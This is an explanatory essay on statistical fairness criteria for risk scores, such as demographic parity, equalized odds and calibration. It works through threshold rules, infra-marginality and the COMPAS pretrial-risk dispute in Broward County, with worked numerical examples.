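# The limits of statistical fairness criteria for algorithmic decisions

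## Risk scores, thresholds and the main fairness criteria

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on statistical predictions treat people justly. Judges consult risk scores when deciding whether to detain a defendant, banks use them to decide who gets a loan, and hospitals use them to choose patients for extra care. The predictions come from past records, in which groups differ in their rates of arrest, unpaid loans or diabetes. Decisions that follow the predictions therefore tend to burden some groups more than others, and much of the field concerns when that is unfair.

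A statistical fairness criterion requires that some number computed from decisions, scores or outcomes be equal across groups, such as the share of people in each group whom a bank turns down, or the share of harmless defendants in each group whom a court locks up. The philosopher Brian Hedden has surveyed eleven such criteria, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. These criteria are popular partly because an auditor can check most of them from a spreadsheet that lists each person's group, decision and outcome, without seeing inside the model.

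Critics reply that forcing these numbers to match can hurt the people the criteria are meant to protect. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argued that it is often better to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same cut-off to everyone. In a rewrite of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) cite a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates across groups.

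### Decisions, outcomes and risk

A *decision rule* takes what the decision maker can see about a person (age, criminal record, income, perhaps race) and returns one of two decisions. D = 1 means the rule flags the person for action, such as detention, and D = 0 means it does not. The *outcome*, Y, is what the decision maker is trying to predict, and nobody knows it at the time of the decision. Before a trial, for example, Y = 1 might mean that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and Y = 0 that they would not.

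*Risk* is the probability of the outcome given what the decision maker knows about the person, written r = Pr(Y = 1 | X), where X is the known facts. It depends on both the person and the evidence, so more information can change the same defendant's risk from 30 percent to 5 or 80 percent. A *risk score* is a model's estimate of r, sometimes on a coarser scale such as 1 to 10. A *threshold rule* flags everyone whose estimated risk reaches a fixed level.

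The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members who have the outcome, and its *risk distribution* is how its members are spread across levels of risk. The average risk in a group equals its base rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that two groups with different base rates must therefore have different risk distributions, whichever facts go into the prediction. The choice of facts changes only how widely risks spread around the group average. Informative facts move risks closer to zero or one hundred percent, while uninformative ones leave them near the average.

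Each person then falls into one of four cells:

| | Outcome (Y = 1) | No outcome (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (D = 1) | true positive, TP | false positive, FP |
| Not flagged (D = 0) | false negative, FN | true negative, TN |

In real data some of these cells are guesswork. If a court detains someone, nobody ever learns what that person would have done outside.

### The criteria

*Demographic parity* holds when the same share of each group gets the decision. For groups A and B, with G for a person's group:

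Pr(D = 1 | G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B)

In terms of the table, statistical parity means that (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) is the same in both groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which uses this name, explains that the criterion is appealing because members of both groups are equally likely to receive a given decision, and an observer who learns the decision learns nothing about the person's group. A lender can't get around statistical parity by using another trait as a stand-in for race. The criterion also makes no use of Y, which is why *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it where records of the outcome are untrustworthy.

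Demographic parity has a weakness: it constrains what share of each group gets the decision, but not which members get it. Dwork and colleagues describe an employer who deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority to build a case against hiring more of them. The employer still satisfies demographic parity if it selects the same percentage of each group.

The error-rate criteria do look at who gets the decision. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the rule flags, FP / (FP + TN), and the *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses, FN / (FN + TP). Equality of the two rates means, respectively:

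Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Pr(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

Under the first condition, harmless defendants in either group are equally likely to be detained. The second matters most when the action is a benefit, such as medical treatment. Under it, sick patients in either group are equally likely to go untreated. The testing researcher Nancy Cole argued for the underlying idea in *Bias in Selection*, where she held that an applicant who would succeed if admitted "deserves a guarantee of fairness in selection" and that their chance of admission should not depend on their group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who favour error-rate criteria today often argue instead that a decision maker who tolerates more mistakes of one kind for one group seems to care less about its members.

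*Equalized odds* holds when both error rates are equal across groups, or more compactly when D is independent of G once Y is fixed. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave it that name and recommended it over demographic parity. A perfect predictor, with D = Y for everybody, always satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity whenever base rates differ, which seems an odd thing to hold against it. And a model that works well only for the majority fails equalized odds, so developers have a reason to collect better data on everyone else. The same paper offers a weaker version, *equal opportunity*, which covers only people with the good outcome: borrowers who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. (Hardt and colleagues code the good outcome as Y = 1. Where Y = 1 is the bad outcome, as in the detention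 example, their condition amounts to equal false positive rates.)

*Predictive parity* runs the conditional the other way. Among the people whom the rule flags, the share with the outcome must be equal across groups:

Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

That share, TP / (TP + FP), is also called precision. When it is equal for both groups, a "high risk" flag is equally strong evidence about a defendant from either group, so a judge who sees the flag has no reason to ask which group the defendant comes from.

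*Calibration within groups* extends the thought from flags to scores. Among people in any group with a score of s percent, s percent have the outcome:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and group g

Calibration within groups is meant to ensure that a score means the same thing for everyone. If 40 percent of men with a score of 40 go on to reoffend but only 25 percent of women with that score do, a judge who treats the score as a 40 percent risk is too hard on the women. Scores that equal the exact risks are always calibrated if group membership is among the facts used to calculate them. But a calibrated score need not be exact. It can ignore most of what the decision maker knows, which a dishonest lender can exploit. When base rates differ between groups, predictive parity and equalized odds conflict except in special cases, so the main fairness criteria usually cannot all be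 met at once. This result was central to the dispute over the COMPAS score in Florida.

### Where the criteria came from

Most of these criteria were proposed long before machine learning researchers became interested in them. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, traced them to American researchers who studied school and job tests after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1966 Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as unequal chances of being hired for people with equal chances of success on the job, which is nearly the same idea as a single threshold. Darlington briefly described a "starkly simple" criterion similar to demographic parity in 1971. Cole's proposal dates from 1973, as does predictive parity, which Linn introduced without endorsing. Petersen and Novick described equalized odds in 1976 and were also early critics of group parity, which they warned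 could sanction the discrimination it was meant to correct. They wanted to treat selection as a problem of maximising expected utility, with the social value of reducing disadvantage explicitly included. Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection*, worked out the mathematics for one kind of utility function, building on a model that Gross and Su had published the year before. Research then largely stopped until computer scientists took up the subject decades later. Dwork and colleagues were early critics of demographic parity among them, Hardt and colleagues repeated the criticism in 2016 while proposing equalized odds, and Corbett-Davies and Goel applied the utility argument against equalized odds as well.

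### A threshold from costs and benefits

The utility argument needs four numbers. In each, the first digit is the action and the second is the outcome, so that b₀₀ is the benefit of leaving alone someone who would do no harm, and b₁₁ the benefit of acting on someone who would. The cost of leaving alone someone who would do harm is c₀₁, and the cost of acting on someone harmless is c₁₀. For a person with risk r, Corbett-Davies and Goel write the expected value of doing nothing, u(0), and of acting, u(1), as

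u(0) = b₀₀(1 − r) − c₀₁r

u(1) = b₁₁r − c₁₀(1 − r)

As r rises, u(0) falls and u(1) climbs, so they cross once. Acting is at least as good as doing nothing when u(1) ≥ u(0). Collecting terms gives

r(b₁₁ + c₀₁) ≥ (1 − r)(b₀₀ + c₁₀)

The left side is what hangs on the decision if the outcome is coming, weighted by its probability, and the right side is what hangs on it if the outcome is not. Solving for r:

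r ≥ (b₀₀ + c₁₀) / (b₀₀ + b₁₁ + c₀₁ + c₁₀)

In simple cases the threshold reduces to a cost divided by a benefit. Suppose detaining any defendant has a cost c, and preventing a violent crime has a benefit b. Then c₁₀ = c and b₁₁ = b − c, while b₀₀ and c₀₁ are zero because releasing someone adds no cost or benefit relative to the starting point. The threshold becomes c / b. If the benefit of preventing a violent crime is four times the cost of a detention, the court should detain defendants whose risk is 25 percent or more. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe this as a society willing to detain four people to prevent one additional violent crime. Somebody has to choose that ratio, because statistics can't supply it, and people who find it monstrous will reject the threshold too.

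The formula does not use a person's group, so two people with the same risk get the same treatment. Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) call this single-threshold fairness in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*. In *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe treating similar people similarly as the narrow view of equal opportunity. On a less narrow view, a decision maker should sometimes discount a difference between people because past injustice produced it, even when the difference is real and predictive.

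The derivation also leans on several assumptions, and each can fail.

- The risks are accurate. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests will overstate that group's risk of offending, and the threshold will faithfully pass the error on.
- The stakes are equal for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that detaining black defendants might, hypothetically, carry a higher social cost than detaining white ones, which could justify a different cut-off for each group.
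- Decisions about one person do not change the value of decisions about another. Infectious disease breaks this assumption, and so does a college that values a mixed class.
- There is no budget. A lender with too little capital for every worthwhile loan has to choose among people who all clear the bar, and other goals may enter the choice.

The case for threshold rules also assumes that the decision maker is neutral about risk, preferring the better average result even when it is less certain. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude only that "threshold rules are often a natural starting point". That seems about right for a medical test when kits are plentiful, but is more contestable for decisions about jail.

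### Two groups under one standard

In this example, all the assumptions hold. The court knows everyone's risk exactly, the threshold is 25 percent, and there are two groups of a hundred people.

| Risk | People in group A | People in group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 0 | flag |
| 40% | 40 | 20 | flag |
| 10% | 40 | 80 | leave alone |

In group A, the rule flags 60 people. Of the 20 scored at 60 percent, 12 have the outcome, and of the 40 scored at 40 percent, 16 do, so 28 flags are correct and 32 are false positives. Of the 40 people it does not flag, 4 have the outcome. In group B, the rule flags 20 people, 8 of them correctly. Of the 80 it does not flag, 8 have the outcome.

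| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 32% | 16% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 47% (32 of 68) | 14% (12 of 84) |
| False negative rate | 12.5% (4 of 32) | 50% (8 of 16) |
| Precision | 47% (28 of 60) | 40% (8 of 20) |

Demographic parity and predictive parity fail, and so does equalized odds, because both error rates differ between the groups. Only calibration holds, because the risks are exact. Yet the rule treats a person with a 40 percent risk the same way in group A as in group B.

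The gaps in false positive rate and precision suggest opposite biases. A harmless member of group A is more than three times as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of group B, which looks like bias against A. But flags on members of A are right more often, so an auditor who looked only at precision might infer that the court requires stronger evidence to flag members of A, and so favours them.

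To equalize selection rates, the court could release the 40 people in group A whose risk is 40 percent. It would then flag 20 percent of each group, but it would still detain people in group B with the same 40 percent risk. Alternatively, it could detain 40 of the people in group B whose risk is 10 percent. Suppose each detention does one unit of harm and each prevented crime is worth four units. Flagging someone at 40 percent risk then gains 0.6 units on average (4 × 0.4 − 1), while flagging someone at 10 percent risk loses 0.6. The single threshold yields a net benefit of 64 units. Either way of equalizing the rates, or any mixture of the two, reduces that by 24 units, which is the smallest possible loss.

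### Infra-marginality

This effect is called *infra-marginality*. The margin is the threshold, the level of risk at which a decision maker is just willing to act. A double standard is a difference at the margin, with members of one group flagged at a level of risk where members of the other are not. Selection rates, error rates and precision are averages that include people far from the margin, such as the 20 members of group A at 60 percent, whom any sensible threshold would catch. When groups have different risk distributions, these averages differ even though the threshold is the same.

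Conversely, the results can hide a double standard. If the court in the example secretly used a threshold of 35 percent for group A and 15 percent for group B, every figure in the results table would stay the same, because nobody in either group has a risk between 10 and 40 percent. But anyone who later came before the court with a risk of 20 percent would be treated differently depending on their group.

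Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an even barer illustration. White drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either 1 percent or 50 percent. Police search anyone at 10 percent or above. Searches of white drivers succeed 75 percent of the time and searches of black drivers 50 percent, which looks just like a lower bar for searching black drivers, and there is only one bar. Simoiu and colleagues credit the first detailed discussion to Ayres in 2002, with signs that researchers knew of the problem by 1993. It has since prompted several attempts at better tests, as *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) recounts, including ones that estimate the thresholds directly from records of police searches. (Biswas and colleagues use the word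 in another sense, for the extent to which decisions depart from a single threshold.)

The numbers in the two-group example were chosen to produce its result, but the pattern is general. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that if the best threshold lies strictly between zero and one, then for almost every set of smooth group risk distributions no utility-maximising policy satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates. "Almost every" has a technical meaning close to the everyday one. The rates do coincide for some distributions, but a tiny change to one of them is enough to make the rates differ. The theorem concerns only exact equality, not the size of the gap. Two groups with nearly the same risk distribution might come within a percentage point of parity with hardly any loss of utility, and finding out whether a given case is like that requires data.

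A single threshold can still be unfair. Cole made a good objection to it in the 1970s, when it was called the employer's model. If a test predicts poorly for some group, fewer of its members can show a high chance of success, so fewer are selected. The same problem can arise in the two-group example. Suppose the court loses every file on group A and knows only that 32 percent of its members have the outcome. Everyone in the group now has a risk of 32 percent, which is over the threshold, so the court flags all 100 people, including the 68 who are harmless. The threshold has not changed and the scores are still calibrated, but members of group A are worse off because their files are missing.

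If the court loses the files on group B instead, everyone in that group is assigned its average risk of 16 percent and released. The false positive rate drops from 14 percent to zero, but the predictions become useless. In a group whose average risk is below the threshold, a developer can therefore lower the false positive rate by making the predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel use this mechanism to argue against the hope that equal error rates will push developers towards better data. They recommend using all the predictive information available, which helps only the people about whom it has been collected.

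## COMPAS in Broward County: equal error rates or equal meaning of scores

The best-known dispute over these criteria concerns COMPAS, risk-scoring software that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. In Broward County, Florida, most people who arrived at the jail filled in a questionnaire. The software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10 for the risks of any new offence, violence and missing a court date. Race was not an input. The county used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial.

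*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the news organisation ProPublica in May 2016, alleged that the software was biased against black people. It opened with two arrests for petty theft. An 18-year-old black woman who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8. A 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted some tools, and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later the woman had no new charges, and the man was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. Two cases prove little about a tool that scored thousands of people, so the allegation depended on the statistics.

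### ProPublica's table and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses scores from 2013 and 2014, which reporters obtained for 18,610 people through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, about 4 percent of the matches were wrong. The reporters then dropped people with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214, of whom 6,150 were black or white. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations, and counted any score of 5 or more as a flag, which covers Northpointe's "medium" and "high" bands.

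| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |
| Unflagged people who did not | 65% (990 of 1,522) | 71% (1,139 of 1,600) |

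Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score. ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for prior crimes, age, sex and later reoffending, and still found black defendants 45 percent more likely to get a higher score.

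The same table supports Northpointe's reply. Among flagged defendants, 63 percent of the black ones and 59 percent of the white ones reoffended, which is predictive parity or close to it. A flag meant roughly the same thing for both groups, and if anything was slightly more reliable for black defendants. Three outside researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, tested whether COMPAS was calibrated and found that it was. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports, for example, that among Broward defendants with a score of seven, 60 percent of white and 61 percent of black defendants reoffended. The last row of the table supports Northpointe less well, since white defendants with low scores were somewhat less likely to reoffend than black defendants with low scores.

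Using a higher cut-off than 5, as some critics also wanted, doesn't remove the disparity ProPublica reported. When the reporters counted only the "high" band as flagged, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged. There is also a case for a low cut-off. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and 15 or more times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. If correct decisions are given a value of zero, ratios of 2.6 and 15 in the threshold formula give cut-offs of about 28 percent and 6 percent risk.

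The table has a flaw that neither side noticed at the time. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had applied their two-year cut-off unevenly, dropping recent cases when the person had not reoffended but keeping them when the person had. With a consistent cut-off date, the overall reoffending rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The false positive and false negative rates barely move, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, and extra reoffenders who resemble the rest don't change the share of reoffenders who were flagged. Precision, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, drops from 61 percent to about 52 if the error rates stay as they were. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but a flag was weaker evidence that any given defendant would reoffend than the original table suggests.

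### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two sets of figures are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of N people in which a share p reoffends. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders, where FNR is the false negative rate, so the number of true positives is

TP = (1 − FNR) × pN

Write PPV, for positive predictive value, for the tool's precision, TP / (TP + FP). The number of false positives is then

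FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate, FPR, is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. Substituting the first line into the second and dividing gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the odds of reoffending in the group, which no choice of score or cut-off changes. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, and the ratio of those rates equals the ratio of the groups' odds of reoffending.

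In Broward County, the odds of reoffending were 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. A tool with the same precision and false negative rate for both groups would therefore have given black defendants a false positive rate 1.63 times as high. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72 percent of black reoffenders but only 52 percent of white ones. Flags on black defendants were also slightly more precise, which lowered the ratio a little.

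The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool never flags anyone who would not reoffend, which makes PPV 1 and the false positive rate zero in both groups. Chouldechova concludes that in all other cases, nobody could have removed the imbalance in error rates while keeping predictive parity.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about the scores themselves, with no cut-off involved. They considered three conditions:

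- calibration within groups;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the negative class, meaning the same for people who do not have it.

All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The reason fits in a few lines. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so

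p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

and therefore

x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If y is less than 1, the equation allows only one value of p, so the base rates must be equal. If y is 1, x must be 0, and the score is a perfect predictor.

When groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all three conditions, but it may not. One score that meets them all assigns everyone the base rate, which doesn't help a judge distinguish between defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared two hypothetical populations with the same average risk but different spreads of risk, and found that a single cut-off still produced different false positive rates. This is another example of infra-marginality, which can occur even when base rates are equal.

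The theorems don't settle which fairness criterion to give up. Chouldechova partly sympathized with ProPublica, and her paper shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences. Suppose a court gives every flagged defendant the longest sentence in some range and everyone else the shortest. Among people who will not reoffend, the average black defendant then serves longer than the average white defendant by the width of the range times the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a one-year range, the difference is about eleven weeks. Among people who will reoffend, it is about ten. When Chouldechova applied sentence ranges modelled on Pennsylvania's guidelines to the Broward defendants, black defendants again had longer average sentences in both outcome groups, except for the most serious class of charge, which had few cases.

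Criminal history could explain some of the gap in false positives. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced that ratio to 1.7. COMPAS drew on more than a hundred facts about each person, so two defendants who match on those four could still differ in risk.

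Equalizing false positive rates while holding precision fixed would have required raising the false negative rate for black defendants from 28 percent to around 70 percent, so the tool would have missed most of the black defendants who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group.

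### The price of equal false positive rates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues took up that suggestion in 2017 and worked out the best such rule. If every detention costs the same and the court faces no further requirement, the best rule is a single threshold, as before. If the court must also satisfy demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule still uses thresholds, but they generally differ by group.

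The proof for false positive rates works by swapping people. Suppose a court detains some lower-risk members of a group while releasing some higher-risk members, and then swaps equal numbers of the two. Higher-risk people are less often harmless, so the court now detains fewer harmless people. It can then detain more high-risk people until the number of harmless detainees returns to its original level. The false positive rate is unchanged, but more people are in jail, and the net increase consists entirely of people who would have committed a violent crime. Any rule that allows such a swap can be improved, and the only rules that don't allow one are those that apply a risk cut-off within each group.

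The paper estimated the loss using data on 3,377 black and white defendants from ProPublica's violent-crime sample. It used its own model of violent rearrest, which excluded race (adding race did not improve it), and compared rules that each detained 30 percent of defendants. In the results below, "low-risk" detainees are people a single threshold would have released.

| Requirement | Low-risk share of detainees | Extra violent crime by released defendants |
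|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates for people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The drawback of the single threshold was that it detained black defendants at a higher rate, 40 percent compared with 18 percent of white defendants. Among defendants who were not rearrested for violence, it detained 32 percent of black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

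The published percentages imply that the single threshold would have released roughly 200 people who were later rearrested for a violent crime, so an extra 7 percent is about 15 more people in a population of 3,377. To equalize false positive rates, the court would have jailed about 140 lower-risk people in place of 140 higher-risk ones. The figure of 15 probably overstates the harm from pretrial release, because the study counted arrests over two years and most defendants wait much less than that for a trial. The harm would still be real, and the victims of those crimes would have a fair complaint.

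In their 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel start with a 25 percent detention threshold, which suits a court that considers preventing one violent crime worth four detentions. In the Broward data, the optimal way to equalize false positive rates is to replace this threshold with separate ones of 17 and 31 percent. The paper gives 17 percent for black defendants and 31 percent for white defendants, but the two figures must have been swapped by mistake. Black defendants have the higher false positive rate under a common threshold, so equalizing the rates requires raising their threshold and lowering the one for white defendants. The same passage also describes the resulting standard as too strict for white defendants and too lenient for black defendants, which fits only if the threshold for black defendants is 31 percent.

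The requirement most directly harms white defendants with risks between 17 and 25 percent, whom the court jails even though, by its own weighing of harms, it should release them. Black defendants with risks between 25 and 31 percent benefit by going free, but some of them will hurt other people. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that most victims of violence know their attacker and that most violent crime happens within a racial group, so many of those victims would be black. They therefore argue that dropping the requirement could make members of both groups better off.

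The argument is sound for white defendants but less secure for black defendants. If one crime is as bad as four detentions, releasing someone with a 28 percent risk is worse than detaining them by only 0.12 of a detention on average (4 × 0.28 − 1), and 72 percent of the people released at that risk would have harmed nobody. Whether black residents are worse off depends on how they weigh the freedom of those people against the crimes of the other 28 percent. If they consider a crime only about as bad as three detentions, the best cut-off for them is about 33 percent, and the supposedly lenient cut-off is about right.

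Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, summarises a related argument by Aziz Huq, a legal scholar who co-wrote the 2017 paper. Huq argues that risk tools put an extra burden on communities where many people are already in prison, because the effects of each incarceration spill over onto others. If these spillovers make detaining a black defendant about a quarter more harmful, the cut-off for black defendants rises from 25 to 31 percent. This would justify the higher cut-off for black defendants, but it gives no reason to lower the cut-off for white defendants to 17 percent. A court persuaded by Huq should estimate the spillovers and set its thresholds accordingly, and the false positive rates would then match only by chance.

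### Blurred scores and extra arrests

A court could match the false positive rates without helping anyone, for example by making the predictions for black defendants less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel tried this on the Broward data by merging larger and larger sets of low-risk and high-risk black defendants and giving everyone in a merged set its average risk. About 21 percent of black defendants were rearrested for a violent offense, which is below the 25 percent threshold, so averaging their scores lowered their false positive rate, just as losing the files did for group B.

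AUC measures the quality of the predictions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The original scores had an AUC of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the gap in false positives did not come from worse information about black people. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57. By then the court was no longer detaining the most dangerous people, and the paper describes those it still held as "simply unlucky".

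The false positive rate for black defendants would also fall if police arrested more harmless black people. Suppose prosecutors start charging low-level drug offences that mostly involve black people, and the new defendants pose little risk of violence and go home before trial. The number of harmless black detainees stays the same, but the number of harmless black defendants grows, so the rate falls. Lowering it from 32 percent to 14 would require more than doubling the number of harmless black defendants. The rate would improve even though police were arresting black residents for things that had previously gone unnoticed.

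Nobody in the debate recommends either of these, and a defender of equal error rates could reasonably add a rule against them. But then much of the protection against unfairness comes from the added rule rather than from equal error rates. A common threshold needs a similar rule, because a court could use the same trick to favour white defendants. There is no evidence that Northpointe did this, although a standard statistical model built by Corbett-Davies and colleagues slightly outperformed its violence score (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73). With either approach, an auditor has to examine the inputs to the scores as well as the resulting decisions.

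### A score that meant less for women

COMPAS did much worse by Northpointe's own standard when researchers compared men with women. In the 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel report that about 55 percent of women with a score of seven reoffended, against about 65 percent of men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, and this two-point gap held across the whole scale. (The 2018 version has the same gap but puts the figures at under 50 percent for women and over 60 percent for men.) ProPublica had also noticed the problem, estimating that 47.5 percent of the women and 61.2 percent of the men in the "high" band reoffended within two years.

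Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, but the score did not take sex into account. A judge who detains everyone with a score of seven or more is therefore holding women to a harsher standard than men. If the score had taken sex into account, the court could have detained fewer people, especially women, with no loss of public safety. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Wisconsin used a tool that takes sex into account, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) its Supreme Court upheld the practice, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate. The challenge was about due process, and the court did not decide whether the practice violated equal protection.

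I expect many people to find this more troubling than the racial gap in false positives, because here a woman and a man with the same risk get different treatment. But to fix it, the tool has to consider sex, which many people want it to ignore. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that scores that openly depend on sex could reduce trust in the courts. Leaving race out of medical models raises the same difficulty.

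### Arrests are not offences

The analysis so far has treated a new arrest as a new crime, but police never identify many offenders. In 2015, they cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova quotes. Some of the people ProPublica counted as not reoffending must have committed new crimes without getting caught.

Using rearrest to measure reoffending would matter less if every reoffender had the same chance of arrest. Suppose police catch 90 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 75 percent in another. If 60 percent of the people with a certain score are rearrested in both groups, the score looks calibrated. But the true reoffending rates are about 67 percent and 80 percent, so the score is biased against the group that police watch more closely. Checking calibration against arrest records can't reveal this bias. ProPublica's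 error rates come from the same records, so they could also be wrong.

Differences in policing could more plausibly explain the racial gap in general rearrests than the gap in violent rearrests. For the two groups to have reoffended equally often in ProPublica's main table, police would have to have caught white reoffenders about three-quarters as often as black ones. That seems possible for minor offences, and the table includes misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence. For violence, where the rearrest rates were 21 percent for black defendants and 12 percent for white defendants, police would have to have caught white offenders only a little over half as often. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite evidence against a gap that large. The racial mix of people arrested for violent offences is in line with what victims report and with what offenders say about themselves in surveys.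 This is why they and others prefer to predict violent crime, and it is a good reason to trust the violence score more than the general one, though agreement between national surveys and arrests doesn't show how police behaved in one Florida county.

Another worry is that even accurate risk estimates reflect past injustice. Black defendants in Broward County had more prior arrests, on average, and prior arrests strongly predict new ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in reoffending are partly a product of social and economic discrimination. They reply that a score can still be right about someone's present risk, and that changing the score doesn't undo the conditions that produced the risk. That's true, but it doesn't settle who should bear the consequences of that history. A court that locks people up according to their present risk has in effect decided that defendants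 should bear them.

### Error rates as evidence

One can reject equal error rates as a requirement and still think they tell us something. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that unequal error rates can be a sign of unfairness even when they are not unfair in themselves. Narayanan takes a similar line, as he did in the textbook he wrote with Barocas and Hardt: fairness statistics are at best diagnostics, which might alert people to discrimination somewhere in the system, and nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy. (Whether any of these equalities is necessary for fairness in principle is a separate question, which philosophers have explored with imaginary coins.)

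The gap in false positive rates is fairly weak evidence about COMPAS. ProPublica found rates of 45 percent against 23, a ratio of 1.9. The 2017 study applied a single threshold to everyone, using a model with no access to race, and got 32 percent against 14, a ratio of 2.3. The comparison is rough because one study looked at all offences and the other at violence. But a gap of that size is about what one would expect from an even-handed tool when groups differ this much in recorded reoffending, so it can't show whether COMPAS was even-handed. The gap did lead people to examine the arrest data, the cut-offs and the effects on defendants, and much of what is now known about the Broward scores came from that work.

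Narayanan doubts that fairness was the right frame. He asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Pretrial detention based on risk locks people up for what they might do, and some legal theorists object that this fails to respect them as responsible agents, whatever the error rates. Defendants may also be unable to understand or challenge a score. Narayanan takes no position on whether such detention is legitimate, but he thinks the argument about disparities has drawn attention away from that question.

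Advocates of a single threshold have some sympathy with this. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention better data, a higher cut-off for everybody, and supervision or social services in place of jail. Replacing jail with supervision would change the dispute, because a defendant wrongly classed as high risk loses far less by checking in with a supervisor than by sitting in a cell. It would also make a lower threshold reasonable, so a court might supervise many more people than it had detained. There is some evidence that risk tools can reduce the use of jail. In Virginia, researchers randomly chose pretrial agencies to adopt guidelines based on a risk tool, and defendants handled by those agencies were nearly twice as likely to be released. Those released were also less risky on average.

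### The law

If an American judge openly used different cut-offs for black and white defendants, courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the Equal Protection Clause. Corbett-Davies and colleagues count this in favour of a single threshold. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions is unlikely to have made race-specific cut-offs easier to defend. Risk scores themselves have been more widely accepted. In 2016 judges in nine states saw them at sentencing, according to Angwin and colleagues, and statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia expressly allowed it.

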